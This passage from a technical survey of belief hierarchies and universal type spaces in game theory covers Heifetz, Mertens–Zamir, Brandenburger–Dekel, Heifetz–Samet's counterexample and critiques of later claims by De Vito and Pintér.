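The Hausdorff case includes the other two, but it needs a different topology on beliefs. The weak topology compares beliefs by the averages they give to continuous functions, and De Vito gives an example of a Hausdorff space on which every continuous real-valued function is constant. Each function then has the same average under every belief, so the weak topology cannot even distinguish certainty of one state from certainty of another.

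Heifetz therefore compares the probabilities of open sets. A measure is close to μ if its probability for each of finitely many chosen open sets is no more than slightly below μ's. Heifetz proves that Δ(X) with this topology is Hausdorff whenever X is, and describes this as the paper's main mathematical contribution. If X is compact or Polish, the new topology is the same as the weak topology, so the earlier constructions are special cases.

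To motivate the generalization, Heifetz imagines that the uncertain parameter lies between 0 and 1 and that a public signal tells the players which Borel subset contains it. This subset may be neither compact nor Polish. For example, if the players learn that the parameter is rational, S is the set of rational numbers between 0 and 1, and neither original theorem applies to it directly.

However, this example does not require a new set of hierarchies. Mertens and Zamir had already noted that their results are purely measure-theoretic when S is a standard Borel space, meaning that it has the same events as some Polish space. Every Borel subset of the interval is such a space. If we treat each fraction as isolated from the others, the space becomes Polish and its events stay the same, because every set of fractions is a Borel set. Brandenburger and Dekel's theorem then applies, and the possible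 hierarchies are the same. The change affects only which states, and therefore which hierarchies, count as close. Heifetz's theorem keeps the original notion of closeness and also covers spaces that are not standard Borel.

Compactness still helps with arguments that find a type as a limit of other types. If S is Polish, the set of all hierarchies is compact exactly when S is, as *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* notes for a more general product of spaces. The same is true of H, and De Vito proved a more general version of that result in 2023. If S is the real line, the hierarchies in which it is commonly certain that the state is 1, 2, 3 and so on have no convergent subsequence, so such an argument may fail.

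### Building a type from best responses

The bottom-up form is convenient for constructing a type with a particular property. In *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, Zoble uses it to study rational play. The uncertain facts here are the players' strategies, so Ann's first-order belief is about what Bob will do. A strategy of Ann's is consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality if some type in the universal space justifies it. The strategy must be a best response to that type's first-order belief, and the type must be certain that Bob's strategy is a best response to his belief, certain that he is certain of the same about her, and so on.

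Every strategy that meets this condition is rationalizable. It is a best response to a belief that assigns probability one to Bob's strategies that also meet the condition, so no round of elimination can remove it. The converse is harder to prove because it requires finding a type for every rationalizable strategy.

Consider a game in which Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. No strategy is ever eliminated. Heads is best for Ann if Bob plays heads, which is best for him if she plays tails. Tails is best for her if he plays tails, which is best for him if she plays heads. This gives each strategy a belief that justifies it, and we can use these four beliefs to build a hierarchy for Ann when she plays heads:

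- At order 1, she is certain that Bob will play heads.
- At order 2, she is also certain that he is certain she will play tails.
- At order 3, she is also certain that he is certain that she is certain he will play tails.

The pattern repeats after four steps. For each rationalizable strategy s, let μ(s) be a belief that justifies s and gives probability one to the other player's rationalizable strategies. A player who chooses s has first-order belief μ(s). Each higher-order belief keeps the probabilities from μ(s) but pairs every strategy t of the other player with the beliefs already assigned to someone who chooses t.

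Each belief has the preceding one as its marginal and gives probability one to coherent sequences built in the same way. The initial segments therefore belong to the sets C_n, and because C = H, the whole sequence is a type, with no need to check whether it belongs to H_1, H_2 and so on. The type also assigns probability one to the other player having a strategy and a type that justifies it, which gives common belief in rationality.

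In a finite game, choosing the justifying beliefs μ(s) causes no difficulty. With infinitely many strategies, beliefs chosen separately for each strategy may vary too irregularly to define the second-order probabilities. The same problem arises in Mertens and Zamir's construction. Their Lemma 2.12 solves it by extending a measure to a set of allowed pairs, provided that the spaces and this set are compact. Here an allowed pair is one of Bob's strategies together with a belief that justifies it.

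Zoble shows that the converse also holds under conditions weaker than compactness. A theorem by Lubin gives the same extension when the set of allowed pairs is analytic, meaning that it is a continuous image of a Polish space. Every Borel subset of a Polish space is analytic. The extension works at every order if the set of rationalizable strategies is also analytic, and Zoble proves that it is whenever the set of allowed pairs is analytic.

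| Payoffs, all bounded | Strategy sets | Is every rationalizable strategy consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Compact and Polish | Yes |
| Continuous | Polish | Yes, as Arieli proved earlier |
| Limits, at each point, of a sequence of continuous functions | Locally compact and Polish | Yes |
| Borel measurable | Polish | Yes, if one adds a suitable axiom of determinacy to set theory |
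| Arbitrary | Polish | Not in every game, given the axiom of choice |

The third row covers many economic models with jumps in the payoffs. For example, suppose two firms set prices between 0 and 1, and the cheaper firm gets all the customers. A firm's profit jumps when its price falls just below its rival's, but it is still a limit of continuous functions in which customers switch more and more abruptly, so Zoble's theorem applies.

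For general Borel payoffs, the set of pairs in which a strategy is a best response to a belief need not be analytic. Zoble's proof for these games therefore assumes that one of the two players has a winning strategy in every infinite game of a certain kind, which does not follow from the usual axioms of set theory. Some restriction on the payoffs is unavoidable, because if the equivalence held for all bounded payoffs, every set of real numbers would have a well-defined length, which contradicts the axiom of choice. Under the continuum hypothesis, Zoble also constructs a game in which the equivalence fails even though the set of best-response pairs is measurable under every probability measure.

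## In what sense the space contains every type

Both constructions produce a space that economists call universal, but they have used the word in several senses. For Mertens and Zamir and for Heifetz and Samet, it means that every other type structure fits into the universal one in exactly one way. Others call a structure universal if beliefs up to some order determine beliefs at all higher orders. Guarino reserves the word for structures that are terminal, complete and non-redundant. A structure can have one of these properties without the others.

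### Complete, terminal and non-redundant

A type structure is complete if the belief maps β_A and β_B are onto. This means that for every probability measure on S × T_B, Ann has a type with that belief, and the same holds for Bob. The signal example is not complete, because Ann's only type, a, is not certain of state 1. Adding finitely many types would not make it complete, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs about S alone if S has at least two elements.

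A structure is non-redundant if different types of the same player always have different hierarchies. The signal example has this property, since b1 and b0 differ in their first-order beliefs. A structure from Ely and Pęski's *Hierarchies of Belief and Interim Rationalizability* lacks it, and can be described with coins. Ann and Bob each privately toss a fair coin, and the state is 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. Each player has two types, heads and tails.

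| Ann's type | State 1, Bob has heads | State 1, Bob has tails | State 0, Bob has heads | State 0, Bob has tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tails | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Whichever side her coin shows, Ann thinks the two states are equally likely, is certain that Bob thinks so too, and so on. Her two types therefore have the same hierarchy. She also has this hierarchy in a simpler structure, where each player has only one type, which gives each state probability 1/2.

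*When Do Types Induce the Same Belief Hierarchy?* gives a procedure for finding such duplicates without writing out any hierarchies. We start with all of a player's types in one group. In the first round, we separate types that give different probabilities to some event about S. In each later round, we separate types that give different probabilities to some event about S and the other player's current groups. Types that are never separated share a hierarchy. The procedure separates b1 and b0 in the first round of the signal example, but never splits a group in the coin example.

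A type structure is terminal if every type structure has exactly one belief-preserving map into it. Such a map sends each type to a type with the same belief, except that each of the other player's types is replaced by its image under the map. De Vito (2023), in *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)*, follows Amanda Friedenberg in using "terminal" for the weaker property that the structure contains every hierarchy found in any type structure.

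The coin structure contains the hierarchy of the one-type structure, but there is no belief-preserving map from the one-type structure into it, so containing a hierarchy is not enough for such a map to exist. The map would have to send Bob's only type to either heads or tails. It would then have to send Ann's type to one that is certain how Bob's coin landed, and neither of her types in the coin structure is certain of that.

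A terminal structure is always complete. Guarino points out that this follows from Lambek's lemma, a standard result in category theory. Given a terminal structure, we form a new one whose types are all the possible beliefs over S and the original types. The belief of a new type μ is μ itself with every original type b replaced by b's belief. By terminality, there is a belief-preserving map φ from the new structure to the original one. If we send each original type to its belief and then apply φ, we get a belief-preserving map from the original structure to itself. The only such map is the identity, so φ sends b's belief back to b. Since φ preserves beliefs, the type φ(μ) then has belief μ, so every belief belongs to some type. No two types have the same belief, because φ sends each type's belief back to that type.

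A complete structure need not be terminal. For compact S, De Vito describes a complete structure in which each player's types are the infinite sequences of zeros and ones, with a continuous belief map onto Δ(S × T_B). If this map were one-to-one, its inverse would also be continuous, because the set of sequences is compact. That is impossible, because Δ(S × T_B) is connected, while the set of sequences splits into two disjoint closed sets according to the first digit. Some distinct types therefore have the same belief, so the structure is redundant and not terminal.

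### What each paper proves

Mertens and Zamir's theorem applies to models that consist of a compact set C of states of the world, a continuous map from C to S, and continuous maps that give each player's belief at every point of C. Players must be certain of their own beliefs. By Property 5, every non-redundant model of this kind is a copy of a belief-closed subspace of Y.

The proof maps each point of C to a state of nature and a hierarchy for each player. This is a point of Y, because a player who is certain of her own beliefs satisfies conditions (a) and (b). The map is continuous and preserves beliefs, so its image is belief-closed. If the model is non-redundant, the map is also one-to-one.

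A redundant model also has a map into Y, but the map merges some of its points. The coin example has four points, one for each combination of the two coins. Matching heads and matching tails both unfold to state 1 with the same two hierarchies, and the two mismatches both unfold to state 0 with those hierarchies, so the image has only two points. In the signal example, all four points stay distinct. Mertens and Zamir show in their Lemma 2.8 that a belief-preserving map into a non-redundant model is determined by how it maps S. Each model therefore has only one such map into Y that leaves S unchanged, which makes Y terminal among compact models with continuous belief maps.

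Property 7 states that Y is minimal, meaning that any model containing a copy of every non-redundant model also contains a copy of Y. This holds because Y is itself non-redundant. Mertens and Zamir also consider any compact spaces Y′ and T′ that solve the same two equations as Y and T. Unfolding Y′ gives a belief-closed subspace of Y. This subspace projects onto S and, by induction on k, onto every Y_k, because T′ contains all beliefs over S and the other players' types. A compact subset of Y that projects onto every Y_k is all of Y, so Y′ maps onto the whole of Y.

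Brandenburger and Dekel's Proposition 2 gives completeness, since the map f from H to Δ(S × H) is onto. H is also non-redundant, because its types are hierarchies and each one unfolds to itself.

To prove terminality, we map each type in any type structure to its hierarchy, which always lies in H. To check that this map preserves beliefs, let t be a type of Ann's with hierarchy h. Then f(h) is a measure on S × H, and replacing each of Bob's types in t's belief with its hierarchy gives another. Both have the beliefs in h as their marginals, so they are equal by Kolmogorov's theorem.

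No other belief-preserving map into H exists. Heifetz and Samet proved that such maps never change a type's hierarchy, so any such map must send t to a member of H that unfolds to h, and the only such member is h itself. This argument requires measurable belief maps but no topology on the type sets, so it covers structures that Property 5 does not.

### Whether completeness is enough

Completeness is easier to work with than terminality because, as De Vito notes, its definition refers only to the type structure itself, not to hierarchies or other structures. One might also expect a complete structure to contain every hierarchy. Friedenberg's *When Do Type Structures Contain All Hierarchies of Beliefs?* (2010) gives conditions under which it does. For Polish S and a complete type structure, the theorem has two parts:

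- If the type sets are Polish, every finite list of beliefs in C_n belongs to some type, for every n.
- If the type sets are compact and the belief maps continuous, every hierarchy in H belongs to some type.

For the first part, we start with any first-order belief of Ann's and extend it to a measure on S × T_B. By completeness, some type of Ann's has this measure as its belief. The same argument shows that all of Bob's first-order beliefs occur. Given a second-order belief of Ann's, we can then replace each of Bob's first-order beliefs with a type that has it, which gives a measure on S × T_B. By completeness, some type of Ann's has that measure as its belief. Higher orders work in the same way. The types we choose for Bob must not vary too irregularly with the beliefs they replace, and De Vito's proof uses von Neumann's selection theorem to choose them.

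This gives a type for each finite order, but possibly a different one each time. The types that agree with a given hierarchy up to order n form a nonempty set that shrinks as n grows. If the type sets are compact and the belief maps are continuous, the sets of agreeing types are closed and have a type in common, which has the whole hierarchy.

Otherwise they may have no common point. *Iterated Dominance Revisited* (Friedenberg and Keisler, 2020) proves this with a counterexample in which the uncertain facts are the players' choices in a game with the following payoffs, with Ann's listed first.

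| | Bob plays L | Bob plays C | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays M | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays D | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

R is never a best response for Bob. Once Ann expects him to avoid it, D is not a best response for her, and the other four strategies survive every further round of elimination. Friedenberg and Keisler build a complete structure for this game with Polish type sets and continuous belief maps. Each type is an infinite sequence of whole numbers, and the second number limits how many rounds of belief in rationality the type satisfies. A type satisfies the first round if it believes that the other player is rational, the second if it also believes that the other player believes the same of it, and so on. Some types satisfy any given finite number of rounds, but no type satisfies all of them.

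The missing types do not violate completeness, which requires only a type for every belief about the types that are present. If a belief of Ann's satisfied every round, then by countable additivity it would give probability one to Bob's choices and types that satisfy every round. There are none, so no such belief exists and Ann needs no type for it. The same argument applies to Bob with the players exchanged. Completeness can therefore hold when the same kind of type is missing on both sides.

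One missing hierarchy represents common certainty that Ann plays U and Bob plays L. These choices are best responses to each other, so a type with this hierarchy would satisfy every round. A structure with one type per player contains this hierarchy.

Friedenberg and Keisler then relabel the types as sequences of zeros and ones. This changes no hierarchy, but the type sets are now compact and the belief maps discontinuous, so compactness without continuity is not enough either. They also show that if we assume only that the type sets are metrizable, we cannot prove from the usual axioms of set theory that every complete structure contains all second-order beliefs.

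Friedenberg's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If S is the real line, no complete structure has compact type sets and continuous belief maps. In such a structure, Δ(S × T_B) would be the continuous image of a compact set, so both it and S would be compact. H still contains every hierarchy in this case, by the unfolding argument.

De Vito extends both parts of the theorem to conditional beliefs, where a player has one belief for each of several hypotheses, such as the positions she might reach in a game with several moves. The hypotheses must form a countable family of Borel events in S, and S must be a metrizable continuous image of a Polish space. For the finite orders, it is enough that the type sets are also metrizable continuous images of Polish spaces. For complete hierarchies, the type sets must be compact and the belief maps continuous, as before. De Vito warns that complete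 structures with these two properties may not exist unless each hypothesis is both open and closed, so the second part can be vacuously true.

### Types with the same hierarchy that behave differently

Manea's example of the safe and risky actions showed that types with the same hierarchy can play differently. Ely and Pęski identify what the hierarchy leaves out, using a game played on the coin structure. Each player chooses a, b or c. A player who chooses c gets 0. A player who chooses a or b gets 1 if both players choose the same action in state 1, or if one chooses a and the other b in state 0. Otherwise the player gets −10.

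If both players choose a after heads and b after tails, their actions match exactly when their coins do, so both get 1 for certain. In the one-type structure, Bob's action cannot vary with the state. If he chooses a or b, then a and b each give Ann 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−10) = −4.5 on average. If he chooses c, they each give her −10. She therefore chooses c, and so does he. Yet the types in the two structures have the same hierarchy. H contains only one type with that hierarchy, and it behaves like the type in the one-type structure.

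The hierarchy omits what Ann would believe about the state if she learned Bob's type. In the coin structure she would be certain of the state, whereas in the one-type structure she would still give each state probability 1/2. Ely and Pęski therefore build hierarchies from these conditional beliefs. Ann's first-order belief is then a distribution over the beliefs about S that she might hold after learning Bob's type. In the coin structure, she gives probability 1/2 to being certain of state 1 and 1/2 to being certain of state 0. Ely and Pęski prove that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game if and only if they have the same hierarchy of conditional beliefs. These hierarchies form the universal space over Δ(S) instead of S, so the standard constructions still apply.

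Ely and Pęski's result depends on their version of rationalizability, in which Bob's action must be independent of the state given his type. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris propose a more permissive version, interim correlated rationalizability, which lets Ann believe that Bob's action is correlated with the state even given his type. In the one-type structure, she can then expect him to choose *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 0, which makes *a* her best choice. Under this version, all three actions are rationalizable for every type in both structures.

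As Gossner and Veiel report in *Strategic Type Spaces* (2026), Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris proved that two types have the same interim correlated rationalizable actions in every game if and only if they have the same hierarchy. In the first round, one of Ann's actions survives if it is a best response to some joint belief about the state and Bob's action that agrees with her first-order belief, so her surviving actions depend only on that belief. Bob's surviving actions likewise depend only on his first-order belief, so Ann's second-order belief determines which of her actions survive the second round, and so on.

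An economist who knows what information the players have, including any coins, can use the stricter version and make sharper predictions. If the economist knows only the hierarchies, the stricter version is risky, because ruling out a and b in this game means assuming there are no coins. Brandenburger and Dekel concluded that one can treat the information structure as commonly known without losing generality. Ely and Pęski accept this for beliefs but not for behaviour under the stricter version, because common certainty of the universal space would force both players to choose c.

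### Smaller spaces for a single game

The universal space keeps every distinction that could matter in some game, so it is very large even when S has two elements. Gossner and Veiel instead fix one game with finitely many players, states and actions. For each type, they record only which actions survive each round of interim correlated rationalizability.

In one of their examples, there is a good state and a bad state, and two players choose a or b. In the good state, both get 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. In the bad state, a player gets 1 more from b than from a, whatever the other player does. Action a survives the first round for Ann if she gives the good state a probability of at least 1/2. It survives each later round if she gives a probability of at least 1/2 to the event that the state is good and a has survived so far for Bob. Action b always survives. This process therefore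 distinguishes types only by the round at which they lose a, if they ever do. Types that give the good state probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 count as the same if they lose a at the same round, although the universal space separates them at the first order.

Gossner and Veiel prove that there is a unique smallest space that keeps this information, and call it the strategic type space. It is countable, because a finite set of actions can shrink only finitely many times. A finite automaton, meaning a finite set of nodes with arrows between them, generates every possible sequence of surviving sets. The example needs two nodes. The node "a and b survive" has arrows to itself and to the node "only b survives", which has an arrow only to itself. If the bad state instead favours b for player 1 and a for player 2, the automaton must also track whether the round is odd or even, because player 1's set can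 then shrink to b alone only in odd rounds and to a alone only in even rounds.

The strategic type space discards players' beliefs. Many beliefs can lead to the same sequence of surviving sets, so a reduced type doesn't determine a player's expected payoffs and can't be used to analyse a different game. A reduced type may also lack the information about correlation that Ely and Pęski's version requires. Gossner and Veiel leave open whether a finite description could include that information.

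In a second paper, *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*, Gossner and Veiel (2026) add a common prior and ask whether such records can themselves serve as types. They draw the state and the records from the distribution that the original model generates, and tell each player only her own record. If the records work as types, repeating the elimination should reproduce them.

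Recording only the final set of surviving actions is not enough. In a version of the mail game with the payoffs above and a probability below 1/2 for the bad state, every type eventually loses action a. If players learn only that b is their final surviving action, they all receive the same message and learn nothing about the state. They still think the good state is more likely, so a survives. The original elimination worked because different types lost a at different rounds, and the final set does not show when each type lost it.

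The full sequence of surviving sets is enough in every game with two actions per player, but not in every game with three. Suppose Ann has the following payoffs.

| | Bob plays x | Bob plays y | Bob plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann plays b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann plays c | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If Ann is certain that Bob's surviving actions are x and y, a always gives her 1, so c is never best. If she is certain that they are x and z, b always gives her 1. In both cases a and b survive, so the record is the same. A player who knows only this record averages the two beliefs. She can then expect Bob to play y in the first case and z in the second, so a and b each give her 1/2 on average and c is her best choice.

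Gossner and Veiel solve this by adding a tag to the record when a set of surviving actions first appears and when it is about to shrink. The tag shows which group of beliefs the player's belief belongs to. The groups are chosen so that averaging beliefs from the same group always gives a belief in that group. There are still only countably many tagged records, and they reproduce themselves in every finite game.

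Gossner and Veiel also prove that finite models with a common prior can approximate, as closely as one likes, the joint distribution of the state and the final surviving sets. This is compatible with the betting game of Dekel and colleagues, where finite models with a common prior could not approximate the behaviour of some types. Gossner and Veiel start from a model that has a common prior, which those types lacked, and they keep the game fixed.

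## Coherent hierarchies that are not types: spaces without a topology

Both constructions use a topology to combine a coherent sequence of beliefs into a single measure. Probability theory itself requires only a measurable space, which is a set together with a list of the subsets that count as events. If "Bob gives E probability at least p" also counts as an event, for every event E and number p, then Ann can have beliefs about Bob's beliefs, and one can define hierarchies and coherency exactly as before.

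But Kolmogorov's theorem no longer applies. Heifetz and Samet construct a measurable space S and a coherent hierarchy over it that no type in any type structure has.

### Shrinking sets of full length

Their example is based on a 1948 example by Andersen and Jessen, which uses sets A_0, A_1, A_2, … of numbers between 0 and 1. Each set contains the next and no number belongs to all of them, yet every event that contains any one of these sets has length 1.

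One can build such sets by bending the interval from 0 to 1 into a circle and grouping together numbers that differ by a rational number. By the axiom of choice, there is a set V_0 with exactly one number from each group. Rotating V_0 by each rational number gives countably many disjoint copies V_0, V_1, V_2, …, which together fill the circle. Let A_n be the union of V_n, V_(n+1) and all later copies. Then A_0 is the whole circle, and a number in V_k belongs to A_0, …, A_k but to no later set.

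The points missing from A_n are those in the first n copies. Suppose these copies contained an event E of positive length. Rotating E by every fraction would give infinitely many events of the same length, but each point of the circle would lie in at most n of them. Their total length would then be at most n, but it must be infinite, which is a contradiction. Every event that contains A_n therefore has length 1.

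We can therefore draw a number x "uniformly" from A_n by giving A_n ∩ B a probability equal to the length of B, for each event B. For each n, drawing x from A_(n−1) and repeating it n times gives a random point (x, …, x) in A_0 × … × A_(n−1), whose distribution is a probability measure ν_n. Dropping the last entry gives ν_(n−1), because drawing x from A_(n−1) instead of the larger set A_(n−2) doesn't change the probability of any event.

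The measures ν_1, ν_2, ν_3, … are therefore coherent, but no measure on the infinite product has them all as marginals. For every n, such a measure would give probability one to the first n entries being equal. By countable additivity, all the entries would then be equal with probability one, and their common value would belong to every A_n, which is impossible because no number belongs to all of these sets.

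### Turning the numbers into beliefs

In Andersen and Jessen's example, one can choose each factor of the product freely, but in a belief hierarchy, S determines all the later spaces. Heifetz and Samet therefore let S be the product A_0 × A_1 × A_2 × …, so that each state is an infinite list of numbers, one from each set. They define a joint distribution μ_n for n states s_0, …, s_(n−1). For n = 3, the distribution begins as follows, where each letter is an independent uniform draw.

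| | Entry from A_0 | Entry from A_1 | Entry from A_2 | Entry from A_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 | x | y | z | w |
| s_1 | u | x | y | z |
| s_2 | v | u | x | y |

The number x appears in s_0 as a member of A_0, in s_1 as a member of A_1 and in s_2 as a member of A_2, so its three appearances have the distribution ν_3. The other diagonals work in the same way. Removing the last row of the table for μ_n leaves the table for μ_(n−1), so these measures are coherent too.

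The next step is to read a sequence of states as a description of the true state and of Bob's beliefs:

- The state is s_0.
- Bob is certain that the state is s_1.
- Bob is certain that Ann is certain that it is s_2.
- Bob is certain that Ann is certain that he is certain that it is s_3.

The pattern continues through all orders. Ann's belief of order n gives these descriptions the probabilities that μ_n gives to the sequences (s_0, …, s_(n−1)). At order 1, she has a belief about s_0. At order 2, she is also certain that Bob wrongly believes in a state whose second number is the first number in the true state. Heifetz and Samet check that measurable operations can recover the states from the beliefs, so statements like this one are events.

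No single measure on S and Bob's complete hierarchies has all of Ann's beliefs as marginals. For every n, such a measure would give probability one to x appearing in s_n as a member of A_n. It would then give probability one to this happening for all n at once, which is impossible. No type of Ann's can therefore have this hierarchy, because replacing each of Bob's types in her belief with that type's hierarchy would produce such a measure.

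All the hierarchies that Ann considers possible for Bob are legitimate types, so they are not the source of the trouble. To see this, let the sequence (s_1, s_2, s_3, …) denote the type of a player who is certain that the state is s_1 and that the other player's type is (s_2, s_3, …).

The trouble does not appear at any finite order either. Let a type be any finite coherent list of beliefs in which each belief is about the state and the other player's shorter lists, and let the type's own belief be the last one in the list. The empty list has no last belief, so let it be certain of some fixed state and of the other player's empty list. For every n, the resulting type structure contains a type that agrees with Ann's hierarchy up to order n, but no type in it has her complete hierarchy.

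S has a topology, since it is a set of number sequences with an ordinary notion of distance, but it has too few compact sets. Ann's first-order belief about the second number in the state is uniform on A_1. Every compact subset of A_1 misses V_0, which cannot have length zero because countably many copies of it fill the circle. The lengths of these compact subsets therefore stay below some number smaller than 1, so Ann's first-order belief is not a Radon measure. Heifetz's theorem for Hausdorff spaces covers this S but excludes Ann's beliefs at order 1.

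### Where each construction fails

In the bottom-up construction, the sets C_n and their limit C still exist, and Ann's hierarchy is in C. But her finite-order beliefs determine only finitely additive probabilities over S × C, so she has no belief over S × C, and C is not a set of types.

In the top-down construction, every measure on S × H_0 still has coherent marginals, and different measures still give different hierarchies. However, no measure gives Ann's hierarchy h, so the map from measures to coherent hierarchies is no longer onto. Brandenburger and Dekel use the inverse of this map, f, to define H_2, H_3 and so on, but f(h) does not exist, so we cannot ask whether it gives probability one to Bob being coherent.

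### Collecting the hierarchies of existing types

Heifetz and Samet nevertheless prove, in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, that every measurable space S has a universal type space. They build it from the set T* of hierarchies that belong to some type in some type structure over S.

Each hierarchy h in T* needs a belief about S and the other player's hierarchies. We get this belief by taking any type t with hierarchy h and replacing the other player's types in t's belief with their hierarchies. The result is countably additive because t's belief is. Every such t gives the same result, because h fixes the probability of every event about finitely many orders, and these probabilities determine all the others. With these beliefs, T* is itself a type structure. As with H, sending each type to its hierarchy is the only belief-preserving map from a type structure into T*.

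Mertens and Zamir started from beliefs about S and derived types from them. This approach starts from types, as Harsanyi did, and Guarino describes it as a return to the implicit approach. It answers whether one structure contains all types, but it doesn't show how to build a type from a hierarchy. To show that a hierarchy belongs to T*, an economist has to find a type structure that contains it, because checking coherency isn't enough.

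Heifetz and Samet's 1999 paper gives a description that starts from C instead. G_0 is the set of coherent hierarchies whose finite-order beliefs extend to a countably additive measure. This excludes Ann. A Bob who is certain that she has the problematic hierarchy is still in G_0, because certainty of a single point is a countably additive measure. But he can't be a type either, because the hierarchy he is certain of is not a type. G_1 therefore keeps only those members of G_0 whose measure is concentrated on S × G_0, and the process continues.

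It resembles the top-down construction, with the existence of a measure in place of coherency. There, countable additivity ensured that no more hierarchies had to be removed after taking the intersection of H_1, H_2, H_3, …. Here the sets G_k may not be events. Heifetz and Samet call a measure concentrated on a set if every event containing the set has probability one. In this sense, the uniform distribution is concentrated on each of A_0, A_1, A_2, …, although their intersection is empty. Similarly, a measure could be concentrated on each G_k but not on their intersection, so one may have to go on removing hierarchies after infinitely many steps.

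Heifetz and Samet therefore continue the process through the infinite ordinals, which extend counting past the whole numbers. The process must eventually stop, because each step before the end removes at least one hierarchy from C. The remaining set is the universal space T*, the largest set of coherent hierarchies that extend to measures concentrated on the set itself.

### Types as lists of sentences

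*Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* also builds the universal space without hierarchies. It forms expressions from events about S using "not", "and" and "player i gives this probability at least p". The description of a player's type is the list of all expressions about that player's beliefs that hold for the type. The universal space consists of the descriptions found in existing type structures.

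One could characterise the possible descriptions by logical rules. For example, a description cannot assign an event both a probability of at least 0.7 and a probability below 0.6. But some rules need infinitely many premises. If Ann gives an event probability at least p for every p below 1/2, she gives it probability at least 1/2. An ordinary logic does not allow this step, because each proof uses only finitely many premises.

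Such a logic would also allow descriptions that fit no state. Suppose S is the set of whole numbers and take the sentences "the state is not 0", "the state is not 1", "the state is not 2" and so on. Any finite number of them can be true together, so no finite proof can derive a contradiction from the list. But no state makes all of them true.

Meier's *An Infinitary Probability Logic for Type Spaces* (2012) allows infinitary formulas and rules of inference. In this logic, a formula follows from a set of premises exactly when it holds at every state where the premises hold, in every type structure. Meier builds a type space whose states are the maximal consistent sets of formulas, that is, consistent sets that become contradictory if any other formula is added. Meier proves that this space is universal and complete for countably additive beliefs.

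Completeness also follows from universality by the earlier argument from Lambek's lemma, but Meier's proof gives an explicit construction. Completeness does not provide the missing type for Ann, because it guarantees a type only for each measure over S and Bob's types, and her hierarchy corresponds to no such measure.

### A stronger form of coherency

De Vito tries to repair the description by strengthening coherency itself. Ordinary coherency requires consecutive beliefs to agree on the probability of every event, while De Vito's "strong coherence" requires them to agree on the outer probability of every set, including sets that are not events. The outer probability of a set is the smallest probability of any event that contains it.

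Ann's hierarchy fails this requirement at the second order. The set of states whose first number is in V_0 is not an event, and its outer probability under her first-order belief is the outer length of V_0, which is positive. At the second order, she is certain that the first number in the true state equals the second number in the state Bob believes in. That number is in A_1, so it is not in V_0. The set therefore lies inside the event that the two numbers differ, which has probability zero, so the set's outer probability is now zero.

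De Vito interprets strong coherence as a limit on language, meaning that a player should not be able to describe at a higher order what she couldn't at a lower one. The main theorem of the thesis chapter states that the universal space consists of exactly the hierarchies that satisfy strong coherence and common certainty of strong coherence. If the theorem were correct, it would restore Brandenburger and Dekel's characterisation for every measurable S.

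However, an ordinary type can also fail strong coherence. Suppose S is the same as in Heifetz and Samet's example, and Bob has one type for each state and is certain of the state that corresponds to his type. Ann has a single type, whose belief about the state and Bob's type is μ_2. This is a type structure because μ_2 is a countably additive measure. But Ann's first two orders are the same as in the counterexample, so the outer probability of the same set drops from a positive number to zero. Her hierarchy is therefore in the universal space but not strongly coherent.

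De Vito's proof that every type is strongly coherent is flawed because outer probability depends on which events are available to cover a set, and the second order adds events that involve Bob's beliefs. Those beliefs can carry information about the state that no event about the state alone expresses. Harsanyi's definition of a type allows this, so the language interpretation is too strict.

The proof of the other direction, that strongly coherent hierarchies extend to measures, also has a gap. It takes a shrinking sequence of events with no point in common and assumes that, for each starting point, some event in the sequence contains none of its continuations. Each continuation is outside the events from some stage on, but that stage can differ between continuations, and there may be no stage at which all of them are outside.

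With Radon beliefs, ordinary and strong coherency coincide, as De Vito states. Suppose an event E at a higher order covers a set A of lower-order points together with all their continuations. Choose a compact set K outside E that has almost all the probability outside E. Dropping the extra coordinate from K gives a compact set K′ at the lower order that contains no point of A. By ordinary coherency, the probability outside K′ is at most the probability outside K, which is only slightly more than the probability of E. The outer probability of A therefore cannot drop at the higher order. Without compactness, K′ need not be an event, so the argument fails.

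### Pintér's claim that every hierarchy is a type

*Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (Pintér, 2018) claims that the universal space over any measurable S contains every coherent hierarchy. Pintér maintains that this does not contradict Heifetz and Samet, because their hierarchy does not meet the paper's definition of a hierarchy. The intuition, which is close to De Vito's, is that players should not learn anything new about the world merely by thinking through their own beliefs, whereas in Heifetz and Samet's example they can.

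But the definition contains no such restriction. It makes Ann's belief of order n + 1 a joint measure on S and Bob's beliefs of order n, leaving out his lower-order beliefs. Since Bob's belief of order n already determines his lower-order ones, this records the same coherent hierarchy more briefly. The two definitions therefore give the same set, and the two theorems do contradict each other.

Pintér offers two arguments against the counterexample. The first concerns a simplified version in which S is A_0 alone and the members of A_1 stand for some of Bob's possible certainties. Pintér is right that this version fails, because events about Bob's beliefs can't distinguish a uniform draw from A_1 from a uniform draw from A_0, and so can't detect the shrinking sets. Heifetz and Samet avoid this problem by including all the sets A_k in S.

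The second argument is that they change the order of the factors in a product, and that A × B differs from B × A. That is true, but swapping the coordinates maps events to events and preserves their probabilities. Reading the numbers in the table of states by rows or along the diagonals likewise makes no difference. The 1999 example therefore stands, and Pintér's theorem cannot be correct as stated.

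Pintér's proof relies on a condition equivalent to strong coherence, which Ann's hierarchy violates. Pintér verifies the condition only for finite unions of rectangles, where a rectangle combines one event about the state with one event about Bob's beliefs. The event that the two numbers are equal is not such a union. It can be approximated by cutting the interval into a thousand pieces and requiring both numbers to be in the same piece, but the first number can then still be anywhere in A_0. It must be in A_1 only if the two numbers are exactly equal.

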